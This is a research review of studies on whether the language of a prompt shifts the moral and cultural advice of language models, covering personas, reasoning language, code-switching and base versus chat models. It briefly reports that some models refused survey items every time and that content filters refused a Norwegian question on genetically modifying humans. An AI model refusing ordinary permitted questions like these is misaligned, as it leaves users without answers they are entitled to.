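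The evidence for three mechanisms is weak. With three tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0167. Claude's result narrowly misses that threshold, and Gemini's misses it clearly. The audit applies this correction to its main finding but not to the residuals. GPT-5.4's residual is about two-thirds the size of Gemini's and in the same direction. Its interval includes zero but also values larger than Gemini's estimate, so there is little reason in the data to say that language affects Gemini and not GPT-5.4.

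Nigeria cannot contribute to the test because its local-language prompts were in English, so the two prompts in each Nigerian pair were identical. The reported averages appear to include these ten pairs, which would shrink each residual by about a ninth.

The grading is another weak point. The two graders' marks correlated at 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation. The paper describes no step for translating the answers, so the graders were apparently comparing Hindi text with English text. But a shared bias towards marking all local-language answers as more individualist could not by itself explain why the residuals for Claude and Gemini have opposite signs, because it would have moved both upwards.

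The description of Gemini as more individualist in the local language also holds only when the user names a country. Without a country, the local language made Gemini's advice 0.75 standard deviations more collectivist than the English baseline. Naming the country may have a larger effect in English, because "I am from India" tells the model something it could not assume and may seem like a request to take the user's background into account. In Hindi, the same sentence is nearly redundant. This difference could produce a positive residual even if Hindi activated no values of its own.

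### How much each language added

An average over nine countries is a poor test of the absorbed-values explanation, which does not predict that every language will shift the answer in the same direction. The scores for individual countries, averaged over the three models, are more informative. The English prompt without a country scored 4.23.

| Country and language | Local language, no country | English, country stated | Local language, country stated | Language residual |
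|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 | −0.12 |
| China (Chinese) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| Russia (Russian) | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 | +0.15 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 | +0.25 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 | +0.10 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.02 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 | +0.13 |
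| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 | −0.01 |

Hindi is the only language that had a large effect by itself. Switching from English to Hindi lowered the score by 1.08 points, and saying "I am from India" in English lowered it by 1.18. Doing both lowered the score to 2.93, whereas it would have fallen to 1.97 if the two effects had added up. Once the user had said she was from India, writing in Hindi lowered the score by only another 0.12 points.

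Audience inference predicts this pattern, because Hindi should matter less when the prompt already states what Hindi would have suggested about the user. But an English sentence about India could activate some of the same values that Hindi does, and each score is based on only 30 answers, so the pattern isn't proof.

The single English baseline makes these shifts harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata warns that comparing every country with a baseline run for the United States partly mixes the effect of country with the effect of condition. However, the baseline prompt contained nothing American and would have been identical for an Indian user. The grading instructions did differ, because they named the user's country even when the prompt did not. The graders were therefore told that the Hindi answers were for someone from India, which may have affected their scores.

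Nigeria is no use for measuring the residual, but it helps show whether the country named to the graders affected their scores. The Nigerian prompts that didn't mention a country were the same English text as the baseline, but the graders were told that the user was Nigerian. The average was 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline. Naming a different country to the graders therefore seems to have made little difference, though they may have had stronger expectations about India.

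The other residuals are hard to explain by absorbed national values. With the country held fixed, none of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Russian made advice more collectivist than English did, though one would expect all four to. German had the most negative residual. Text in these languages may not reflect the values that surveys find, and some of the differences may come from wording, since Google Translate produced the prompts.

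Audience inference also predicts that a language spoken in many countries will provide less evidence about the user. The Spanish result fits this prediction. Prompting in Spanish moved the score only a quarter as far as stating a Mexican identity in English, whereas prompting in Hindi moved it nine-tenths as far as stating an Indian identity. But prompting in Chinese moved the score only about two-fifths as far as stating a Chinese identity, even though most Chinese speakers live in one country.

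### A user's country and a model's role

Many studies ask the model to play a person from a particular country, for example by answering as an Egyptian would, without telling it anything about the user. A model that complies shows that it has some idea of what Egyptians think, but it may still give an Egyptian user the same advice as anyone else.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether models answer differently under four kinds of prompt. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey (WVS) to four models, for 13 combinations of language and country. The prompt gave no country, said the user was from the country, asked the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. This produced 21,008 responses.

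The first number in each cell below is the average distance between the model's answer and its answer to the plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is how much closer the answer came to the matching survey results.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.128 (+0.012) | 0.128 (−0.034) |
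| User is from the country | 0.166 (+0.007) | 0.150 (+0.018) | 0.168 (+0.038) | 0.169 (−0.007) |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.193 (+0.031) | 0.192 (+0.019) | 0.216 (+0.059) | 0.216 (+0.020) |
| Predict the answer of a person from the country | 0.261 (+0.073) | 0.209 (+0.019) | 0.238 (+0.075) | 0.255 (+0.034) |

In all four models, telling the model about the user changed its answers least, asking it to play a part changed them more, and asking it for a prediction changed them most. Studies that rely on personas will therefore tend to overstate how much a model adapts to its users. GPT-5.4 came ten times closer to the survey results when it predicted a person's answer than when it answered a user from the same country, so it evidently had more information about national opinion than it used when answering the user.

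The language-only row looks weaker than it should because three of the 13 combinations were in English, where the prompt without a country is the baseline itself and its shift should be close to zero. Wedgwood and colleagues also wrote every prompt in the language of the country concerned. No prompt paired an Indian user with English or an American user with Hindi, so their data do not yield a language residual.

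Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) came closer in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, but they used personas. They collected 332,640 responses by giving 10 models 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. Some prompts asked, in the local language, for the perspective of a human in general. Others asked for the perspective of an Egyptian person, for example, in either Arabic or English.

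Changing the language altered the answers about as much as changing the persona did. On the WVS questions, the spread of answers between countries, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.16 when only the language varied and 0.18 when only the persona did. But the persona brought the answers closer to those of real people than the language did. On individualism, the models' scores correlated with human scores across countries at 0.36 with the local language alone, 0.78 with a persona in English, and 0.59 with a persona in the local language. If each language carried its speakers' values, adding the local language to the persona should have raised the correlation.

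Some of these differences come from the wording of the questions. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the official Arabic version of the WVS item on "having casual sex" refers to sex outside a formal marital relationship, so a model that gives a lower rating in Arabic may be answering a different question. They also found that a prompt without a persona is a less neutral baseline than it seems. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes rated it very important and sometimes not important at all, in the latter case explaining that an AI has no need for leisure.

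### When the language and the persona disagree

Unlike the two studies above, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, asked models to answer as an American in a language other than English. They tested ten American and ten Chinese models. In English or Chinese, they told each model that it was American, told it that it was Chinese, or did not mention its nationality. The model then answered a moral foundations questionnaire and 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, 20 times in each condition.

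The researchers compared each model's answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American participants, using cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical pattern. On the WVS items, matching the prompt language to a participant's nationality raised the similarity by 0.042, and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014. These effects are much smaller than the models' general lean towards American answers. Without personas, the models' similarity to American participants on the WVS items was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants.

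The mismatched cells show that a persona hardly reduced the effect of the language. The interaction between persona and language was 0.003 on the moral foundations questionnaire, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.006 on the WVS items, where the matching language helped slightly more when the persona matched too. In the audit's Indian prompts, by contrast, Hindi had little additional effect once the country was stated.

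This is evidence against a simple version of author inference, in which the language matters only as a clue to the nationality of whoever is answering. The language still made a difference when the prompt included that nationality. The result is much less informative about audience inference, because Haslett and colleagues never specified who was asking. A Chinese questionnaire suggests a Chinese reader even when the model has been told to answer as an American.

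The personas may also have been too weak to establish who was answering, since they changed the answers so little. They did affect which questions the models would answer. Without a persona, five of the 20 models refused at least one WVS item every time, so the researchers left them out of that analysis. With a persona, they left out only three.

#### A model that does not write

A recent study removes one complication, the language of the reply, by using JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 for making quick decisions inside other software. JEV takes a description of a situation and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

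Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave JEV the 24 items of Hofstede's questionnaire in English and Arabic. JEV answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched for age and gender, and with no persona. They phrased the requests in eight ways and collected 288,000 answers.

In the main version of the test, JEV's answers without a persona lay at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic on a line from the average profile of its American personas (0) to that of its Saudi personas (1). Arabic alone did not move JEV towards Saudi answers, although one might have expected it to under either explanation. However, the answers were still far from the American average in ways this line does not capture.

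One of the eight versions was an exception. Its prompt said that a respondent had been asked the question and that no description of the person was available, and JEV had to predict the person's answer. Its answers were at 0.13 in English but 0.53 in Arabic, midway between the Saudi and American personas. JEV seems to use Arabic as a clue to a person's background mainly when predicting that person's answer. This is one result out of 16, so it needs repeating, but it fits the gap between prediction and advice that Wedgwood and colleagues found in GPT-5.4.

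For the American personas prompted in Arabic, the stated identity does not match the prompt language. The difference between Saudi and American personas was smaller in Arabic than in English, so Arabic did not move all personas equally towards Saudi values. Measured along the direction of the gap between the two countries' published Hofstede scores, the difference between the personas was 87% of that gap in English and 62% in Arabic.

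Asseri and Asseri traced this by mixing languages within a prompt. With English questions, the personas covered 103.5% of the published gap when their descriptions were in English and 97.2% when they were in Arabic. With Arabic questions, they covered 71.6% with English descriptions and 70.2% with Arabic ones. The language of the questions therefore affected JEV's answers much more than the language of the persona descriptions.

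When asked in English whether employees should never break an organisation's rules, Saudi personas agreed more than American ones, but in Arabic the two gave almost the same answer. The contrast may be weaker in Arabic generally or only in this translation, and testing only one translation cannot separate the two. JEV's command of Arabic may also be part of the reason, since TypeSafe trained it mainly on English. Most of the 24 items concern work and daily life, and none calls for a moral verdict.

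Asking a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language also does not fully reproduce the effect of using that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 requests for advice about friends, family and work. In a forced choice, the models recommended confronting the other person in 34.1% of cases in English and 28.8% across 12 other languages. When they answered the English questions in English as native speakers of those languages, the share was 32.3%, so the persona reproduced only about a third of the change.

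### What a residual can establish

Stating a country had a clear effect in several of these studies, but that doesn't show that the prompt language works by suggesting a country. Suppose "I am from India" lowers a model's rating of divorce by 0.6 points and writing the prompt in Hindi lowers it by 0.3. Both effects could come from the model guessing the user's opinion, but the Hindi effect could instead come from values learned from Hindi text, and the numbers would be the same. A better test is whether Hindi loses its effect once the user has stated her country.

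Even that loss can mislead if both cues push the answer to the end of the scale. This is unlikely in the audit's Hindi results, where the lowest score was 2.93 on a scale that goes down to 1.

A residual shows only that the prompt language had an effect that stating a country did not replace. The language may have activated values, hinted at the user's education or the adviser's location, or changed the meaning of the question. A residual near zero may hide effects that cancel out. For example, the audit's German and Portuguese figures, −0.25 and +0.25, would average to zero.

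People usually state facts that they want the listener to consider, so a model may also treat "I am from India" as a request for advice suited to India. An experimenter can test for this by having the user mention the country in passing, for instance in a complaint about the queue to renew an Indian passport. If the answer changes much less than it does after the explicit statement, part of that statement's effect came from the implied request.

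### A fuller design

A better experiment would vary the user's stated expectations and the adviser's stated identity, as well as language and country.

| Factor | Levels | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | English, Arabic | The language from everything stated in the prompt |
| User's country | None, Egypt, United States, Brazil | Absorbed values from a tendency to adapt more in one language |
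| User's own view | None, approves, disapproves | Her expected opinion from her circumstances |
| Adviser | Unspecified, a service in Cairo, a service in Chicago | Author inference from the other explanations |

The design includes Brazil because neither prompt language suggests a Brazilian user. A Brazilian writing in Arabic is very unexpected, and comparing her with the American would show whether the results depend on something peculiar to Americans. Each statement of identity has to be in the language of the prompt, with a smaller test that mixes the two languages as Asseri and Asseri did.

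Crossing all the levels gives 72 cells. The number of dilemmas matters more than the number of times each is repeated, because ten dilemmas are too few to represent moral questions in general. If answers vary as much as Claude's apparently did in the audit, an 80% chance of detecting a residual of 0.1 points would require about 250 dilemmas. Comparing the residuals for Egyptians and Americans would require about twice as many. With 500 dilemmas, each model would give 36,000 answers, about a ninth of the number Bulté and Rigouts Terryn collected.

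The researchers should decide beforehand how small a residual must be to count as negligible. With a threshold of 0.1, they could call a model insensitive to language only if its whole interval fell between −0.1 and +0.1. GPT-5.4's interval in the audit does not fall entirely within that range. They should also report each language separately, hide the user's country from the graders, and have bilingual people grade a sample of the answers in both languages.

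If Arabic still made answers stricter for Egyptians, Americans and Brazilians alike when the prompt stated the user's view and specified the adviser, an absorbed cluster of values would be the most likely explanation. If Arabic made answers stricter for users who disapprove of cohabitation and more tolerant for those who approve, the model would be deferring more to the user's view in Arabic. If the gap appeared only when the adviser was unspecified, the model had probably been assuming that an adviser who writes in Arabic works somewhere like Cairo.

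## Separating the language read from the language reasoned and answered in

An experimenter can keep the user's message the same and change only the language in which the model reasons about it. The reasoning language isn't evidence about the user, because the experimenter chose it. If the same Arabic question gets a stricter verdict when the model reasons in Arabic than when it reasons in English, audience inference cannot fully explain the difference. But if the verdict changes only with the language of the message, the model could be inferring its audience, or reading Arabic might be enough to activate absorbed cultural values.

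Reading alone seems to be enough to affect a model's answers somewhat. The decision model JEV never writes text, yet its answers changed with the language of the questions. Chance is an unlikely cause, because Asseri and Asseri found the answers highly repeatable (an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 is perfect).

### Moral verdicts in English and Chinese

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the dilemma independently of the language the model reasoned and answered in. They took 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They also took 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark and rewrote them in the same first-person style. Language models translated each set into the other language. A system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's message, told the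 model to reason and answer in English or in Chinese. The model then judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly.

Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when told to, and two others produce no separate reasoning.

Changing the reasoning language moved the share of "wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 on the Chinese ones, while changing the story language moved it by 3.5 and 3.3 points. Chinese reasoning usually made the models more lenient. The rates that Li and colleagues list for each model give somewhat different averages, but the reasoning language still has the larger effect, at 11.3 points against 7.2 on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 against 2.0 on the Chinese ones.

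They repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate on eight of the models, and the individual results show where the average comes from.

| Model | Effect of story language (points) | Effect of reasoning language (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.7 | 2.8 |
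| Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 7.8 |

Three models account for nearly all of the difference between the averages. In the other five, the two effects are within about a point of each other.

#### Verdicts that changed in both directions

The share of "wrong" verdicts can stay the same while many individual verdicts change, if as many become harsher as become more lenient. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story language reversed 18.3% of verdicts, averaged over the nine models, and changing the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. Changing the story language therefore reversed individual verdicts at least as often as changing the reasoning language, but its effects on the overall share largely cancelled out.

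Some of those reversals probably have nothing to do with culture. Translating a story changes its wording, and Li and colleagues did not test how many verdicts an English paraphrase would reverse. Changing the reasoning language leaves the story unchanged, so a consistent move towards leniency is less likely to be an accident of wording.

Comparing only English throughout with Chinese throughout would have missed some of this. On the Reddit dilemmas, four of the nine models (Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok and GLM) were about equally sensitive to the story's language and the language they reasoned and answered in, but on the Chinese dilemmas they were more sensitive to the story's language. Li and colleagues also estimate that in about half of the unstable Reddit cases, and 41% of the Chinese ones, changing either language alone would reverse the verdict. They inferred this from overall rates and did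 not follow each story through all four conditions. If the estimate is right, much of the instability comes from close cases where almost any change can reverse the verdict.

#### A Chinese speaker or the Chinese language

These results fit both absorbed values and author inference. The verdicts changed with the language of the reasoning, which reveals nothing about the user, and absorbed values would explain that. But the instruction to reason in Chinese began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". It also changed who was supposed to be judging, so author inference would produce the same shift.

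Ernie's results suggest that the description mattered. Li and colleagues gave it Chinese dilemmas in Chinese and told it to reason in English, but it always reasoned in Chinese. It judged 43.6% of narrators to be in the wrong under that instruction, and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Because it reasoned in Chinese in both conditions, the language of its reasoning cannot explain the gap. The language of its written explanation is also an unlikely cause, because the required format put the verdict first. Telling the model that it was a native English speaker may have been enough to cause the gap.

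The effect does not depend entirely on such cases. In the six models that nearly always reasoned in English when told to, the reasoning language still had the larger effect, at 5.2 points against 3.5. In a small follow-up with 30 stories, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. Fewer verdicts then differed from the English ones than under the original Chinese instruction. The share fell from 50.0% to 36.7% in Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% in Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% in Claude. For Qwen and Claude, the drop was about one story each.

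The experiment is also a weak test of audience inference. The request for a verdict had the same wording in every condition and asked about the story's author. A story in Chinese therefore suggested that its narrator was Chinese, but the user could have been someone else. To test audience inference properly, the experimenter would have to write the whole request in Chinese and make the narrator the user.

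If Chinese reasoning activated a different set of values, considerations such as loyalty or authority should gain or lose importance. Li and colleagues had five models rate how prominent each moral foundation was in each story, then calculated how well those ratings predicted the verdicts. The foundations kept nearly the same order of importance across language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models' overall harshness changed most. They seem to have applied similar priorities with a different threshold. Similarly, the English and Chinese profiles coincided in the study by Farid and colleagues.

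That threshold could be a value learned from Chinese text. It could also result from less reasoning, since the Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English. Some of that difference arises because Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the researchers also found that shorter explanations tended to accompany more lenient verdicts. They suggest comparing answers of similar length and asking for a verdict without reasoning.

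Some explanations suggest that the models changed their assumptions about the facts. In one Reddit story, a couple who lost their apartment to medical debts move in with the wife's sister and shower together, and the sister asks them to shower separately. In the all-English condition, a model called this an unnecessary restriction on guests under great stress. In the all-Chinese condition, it sided with the sister, explaining that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the story places the family in China, but a model that imagines them there can apply the same values and reach a different verdict. Li and colleagues chose this example because the verdict changed so much, so it does not show how often this happens.

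### Length and wording in English and Norwegian

In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt language and the reply language independently. They asked five models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Phi-4-multimodal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life. The table gives the average reply length in words.

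| | Reply in English | Reply in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 428 | 204 |
| Prompt in Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the prompt language affects the length of the reply, but English prompts produced an average of 316 words and Norwegian prompts 306 across both reply languages. Replies were much longer when the prompt and reply languages matched (386 words) than when they didn't (236). As the researchers acknowledge, only the mismatched prompts contained an instruction such as "answer in Norwegian", which may have shortened the replies. Adding "answer in English" to the English prompts would test this.

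Counting words also exaggerates the difference in length, because Norwegian joins words that English keeps apart. For English prompts, the Norwegian replies were 52% shorter than the English ones in words but only 25% shorter in tokens.

None of this shows whether the models took different positions. The researchers converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the average similarity between replies to the same question was 0.83. That shows the replies discussed similar things, but it doesn't establish that they agreed, since a reply that defends white lies and one that condemns them would also share most of their subject matter. Many of the questions, such as "What are the principles of utilitarianism?", hardly call for a position. A few do, such as whether lying is ever ethical and whether animals should have the same rights as humans, and comparing the positions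 taken on those would be more informative.

Length can still affect a moral score. If a model says in English that euthanasia may be permissible and adds three paragraphs of safeguards, but in Norwegian says only that it may be permissible, a grader may rate the Norwegian reply as more permissive.

The refusals depended on the prompt language, since all 26 occurred with Norwegian prompts, half of them when the reply was supposed to be in English. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Phi-4 all refused to answer in Norwegian whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans. The researchers ran all three on Microsoft's Azure service and attribute the refusals to content filters. A shared filter seems more likely than three models each having learned to refuse the same question in Norwegian.

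#### The second reader

The language requested for an answer can suggest an audience. Nguyen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in English which brands of infant formula it recommended. When it replied in English, it named American brands such as Similac and Enfamil. When they asked the same question in English but requested an answer in Norwegian, it listed "recommended brands in Norway" and advised checking that the product met the Norwegian health authorities' requirements. The model apparently assumed that someone in Norway would use the answer.

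Asking for a reply in Arabic could likewise lead a model to tailor its moral advice to an Arabic-speaking reader. The experimenter can avoid this by asking for a rating from 1 to 5, which doesn't require an answer in either language, and varying only the language of the reasoning.

### Prompts that mix two languages

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that the same mixture of languages can have quite different effects inside a model depending on how it is put together. A prompt written half in English and half in Korean therefore doesn't necessarily give a model half the exposure to Korean, or lead to moral answers about halfway between those it gives in the two languages.

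They compared questions with English grammar and some foreign words, such as "Who wrote" followed by the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*, with questions that had foreign grammar and some English words. The experiment covered ten models and nine languages besides English. For each mixed question, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the words of the question and compared them with its activations for the pure English and pure foreign versions. Their measure, anchor bias, is

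anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the foreign version,

after a correction for how similar unrelated questions look to that model. A positive score means that the model represented the mixed question more like the English one.

Questions with English grammar averaged +0.25, and those with foreign grammar averaged −0.32. But the questions with English grammar also contained more English, about 59% of tokens compared with 40%. When Park and colleagues kept only questions that were 45% to 55% English, the gap fell from 1.30 to 0.38 in Aya Expanse 8B and from 1.74 to 0.55 in Qwen3.5-9B. Grammar still had an effect of its own, but it was much smaller than the original gap.

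A test on Korean separated vocabulary from word order more directly, using a scale on which pure English questions score +1 and pure Korean questions score −1. Across three models, questions with English words in Korean order averaged +0.65, and those with Korean words in English order averaged −0.88. The mixed questions were therefore closer to the language that supplied their words, although word order shifted them somewhat toward the other language.

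Researchers testing moral answers should therefore measure where each mixed prompt falls for each model instead of counting words. They should also keep the script the same, because when Park and colleagues rewrote mixed Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, the gap between English and Hindi grammar in Aya Expanse grew from 1.08 to 3.74.

Mixed prompts could help separate the two explanations because they can be strong evidence about the user while leaving the model closer to English internally. In tests by Park and colleagues, questions with Hindi grammar and English words still had a positive anchor bias, averaging +0.53 across the models. Someone who writes Hindi sentences full of English nouns is very probably Indian, so audience inference predicts nearly the same advice about divorce as for a prompt entirely in Hindi. If a cluster of values instead becomes active to the extent that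 the model represents the prompt as Hindi, the mixed prompt should have a much smaller effect than pure Hindi. The assumption that values follow the model's internal representation of language needs testing, because Park and colleagues used only factual questions, and two activations can be similar without carrying the same values.

### Limits on controlling the reasoning

If a model does most of its reasoning in a shared space centred on English, asking it to reason in Arabic may change only the language of its written reasoning. So even if its verdict stays the same, the model could still have absorbed different values from Arabic text.

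Models also often fail to reason in the language requested. In one test in *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), researchers asked for reasoning in Telugu about French questions, and 62% of it was in English. With Japanese questions, 55% was in Chinese. An experimenter therefore has to check the language of every reasoning text. Discarding texts in the wrong language could bias the comparison, because a model may switch to English mainly when a dilemma is difficult.

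Stronger control over the reasoning language can make the model reason worse. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the method that achieved nearly complete control also gave the lowest accuracy. For languages with plenty of training text, the choice of method usually changed accuracy by only a point or two, so the loss of accuracy is less of a concern for English and Chinese than for Telugu or Swahili.

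Reasoning in English has drawbacks too. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reasoned better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating the question sometimes led to mistakes they would probably have avoided by staying in the original language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning in the language of the question lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but improved it on culturally grounded ones.

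Suppose a model reads a Telugu story about a dowry dispute and gives a stricter verdict when it reasons in Telugu than when it reasons in another language. It may have understood the family's obligations better, lost track of who promised what, or drawn on values from Telugu text. Asking it to state the facts and explain the obligations in both conditions would help to rule out differences in comprehension before anyone attributes the verdict to values.

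## Comparing base models with chat models

Comparing a chat model with the base model it came from can show when in training a language-only shift arises. The argument for using this comparison to separate the two explanations has three steps:

1. Nobody has trained a base model to please the person asking.
2. If its moral answers already shift with the prompt language, the shift must come from the training text.
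3. If a shift appears or grows only after post-training, it must come from what the model has learned about users' expectations.

Suppose a base model rates divorce 0.6 points lower in Hindi than in English, and its chat model has the same gap. By this argument, the model absorbed the gap from Hindi text. If the gap is instead 0.1 points in the base model and 0.6 in the chat model, audience inference accounts for most of the chat model's gap. But each of the argument's three steps needs more support.

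### What a base model has learned about readers

A base model may show some deference to its audience even though no rater has scored its answers. Recent base models were probably trained on many chatbot conversations, because web text collected since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 includes conversations that people posted online. Developers may also add question-and-answer material late in pretraining. Given an Arabic question in that format, a base model might predict the reply of a chatbot already trained on human ratings to be agreeable, and so reproduce some of that chatbot's deference.

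The encoders that researchers tested in 2022 avoid this problem, but they are too limited to represent current models. OLMo is a better candidate because researchers can search its training data for chatbot transcripts in each language.

The second step is true almost by definition, since a base model learns only from its training text. But this doesn't show that the text gave the model a cluster of values. The model may instead be inferring who the author is, or predicting how writers adjust to their readers.

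The experimenter has to specify the writer and the reader in the base model's prompt. She could present each question as part of a survey that a Swedish nurse filled in for a Swedish research institute, and give this same description in Arabic and in English. If the Arabic version still produced stricter answers, an absorbed value would be a more likely cause.

### Post-training can install values

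Post-training can teach a model to please its users, but it can also change the views it expresses to everyone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned (chat) versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from an American election survey. All three base models gave answers near the political centre, while all three chat models gave answers close to those of strong Democrats.

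*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that instruction tuning moved three families of open-weight models to the left. None of the prefixes it tried before the questions moved the tuned models to the right side of the political spectrum. This result is easier to explain if the tuned models take the same position with everyone than if they guess what each user expects. The result also suggests that post-training can suppress a shift that a cue in the prompt would otherwise cause.

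Negru and colleagues, who also suspect post-training, argue that the web is too large and diverse for developers to have deliberately slanted the pretraining data by much. But a model can absorb values from Chinese text without anyone intending it, so this is a weak argument against pretraining as the source.

Post-training that instills values mainly in English can create a gap between languages by itself. Suppose a base model rates the acceptability of divorce at 3.0 in both English and Hindi. Post-training raises the English rating to 4.0, but only half of the change carries over to Hindi, which rises to 3.5. Post-training then accounts for the whole 0.5 gap, with no contribution from Hindi text or a guess about the user. The gap would remain even when the user states her nationality, so a researcher looking only at the language residual would mistake it for an absorbed value cluster.

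*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports a pattern that could arise this way. In English, French, Italian and Portuguese, models mostly gave answers that reflected secular and self-expression values. In Hindi, some models' answers reflected traditional and survival values instead. But the Hindi prompts could also have activated values learned from Hindi text or led the models to infer an Indian user, and we can't tell which from the chat models' answers alone.

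Post-training can also remove a gap between a model's answers in different languages without changing any values. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that post-training created disparities in how models handled English dialects and opinions from different countries, but improved their capabilities in several languages. If a base model misreads a Hindi dilemma that the chat model understands, the gap may close for that reason alone.

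#### A test with Danish and Dutch

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training without using a base model. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country. They argue that a model's answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if its values come from pretraining, and American opinion if its values come from post-training, which is mostly in English.

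Researchers tested three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They prompted each model to write replies from an imagined survey of random people about a topic. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with results from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three of the six did the same in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. In Danish, early models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward American opinion, and later models did so less. Neither prediction therefore held in every case.

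Even a clear American lean in the Dutch answers would not have shown that post-training was the cause, because American views can also carry over from the English text in pretraining. Testing the base versions of Gemma would help. If they already gave American answers in Dutch, post-training could not be the original source of the lean.

The measurements were also noisy. The best correlations between a model's answers and survey results were only around 0.4, and a model's consistency predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skills did. Most of the countries' survey results correlated with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, which makes it hard to tell a Dutch pattern of answers from an American one. Also, a model that imagines other people's replies is predicting more than advising, and its predictions can differ considerably from its advice.

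### Model families that changed in different ways

Post-training moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* gave models scenarios such as a dinner in India where guests usually wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. After instruction tuning, Llama allowed the preference much more often than its base version did, and Qwen somewhat more often. DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards following the norm, Mistral more than DeepSeek.

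The researchers looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it trained Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, while Mistral describes its model mainly as a demonstration of instruction tuning. This difference might explain why Llama became more accommodating, but the researchers acknowledge that the descriptions are too general to establish a cause.

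The preference in these scenarios belongs to a character, so a model that allows it is not necessarily deferring to the user. The result is still relevant to shifts caused by language alone, because the models followed norms more in South Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones. If a Hindi prompt leads a model to assume the dinner is in India, training that gives norms more weight could widen the gap between its Hindi and English answers, even if the model does not infer what the user wants to hear. The study used mainly English prompts, so it did not test this.

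Some of the difference between the base and chat models may come from the format. The researchers prompted models to respond with exactly one of two labels, and the paper does not describe how they adapted this for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The order of the options can also affect the answers. In a separate survey about what it would personally do, OLMo chose the norm 42% of the time when the norm was option A and 88% when it was option B.

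#### Moral directions before and after post-training

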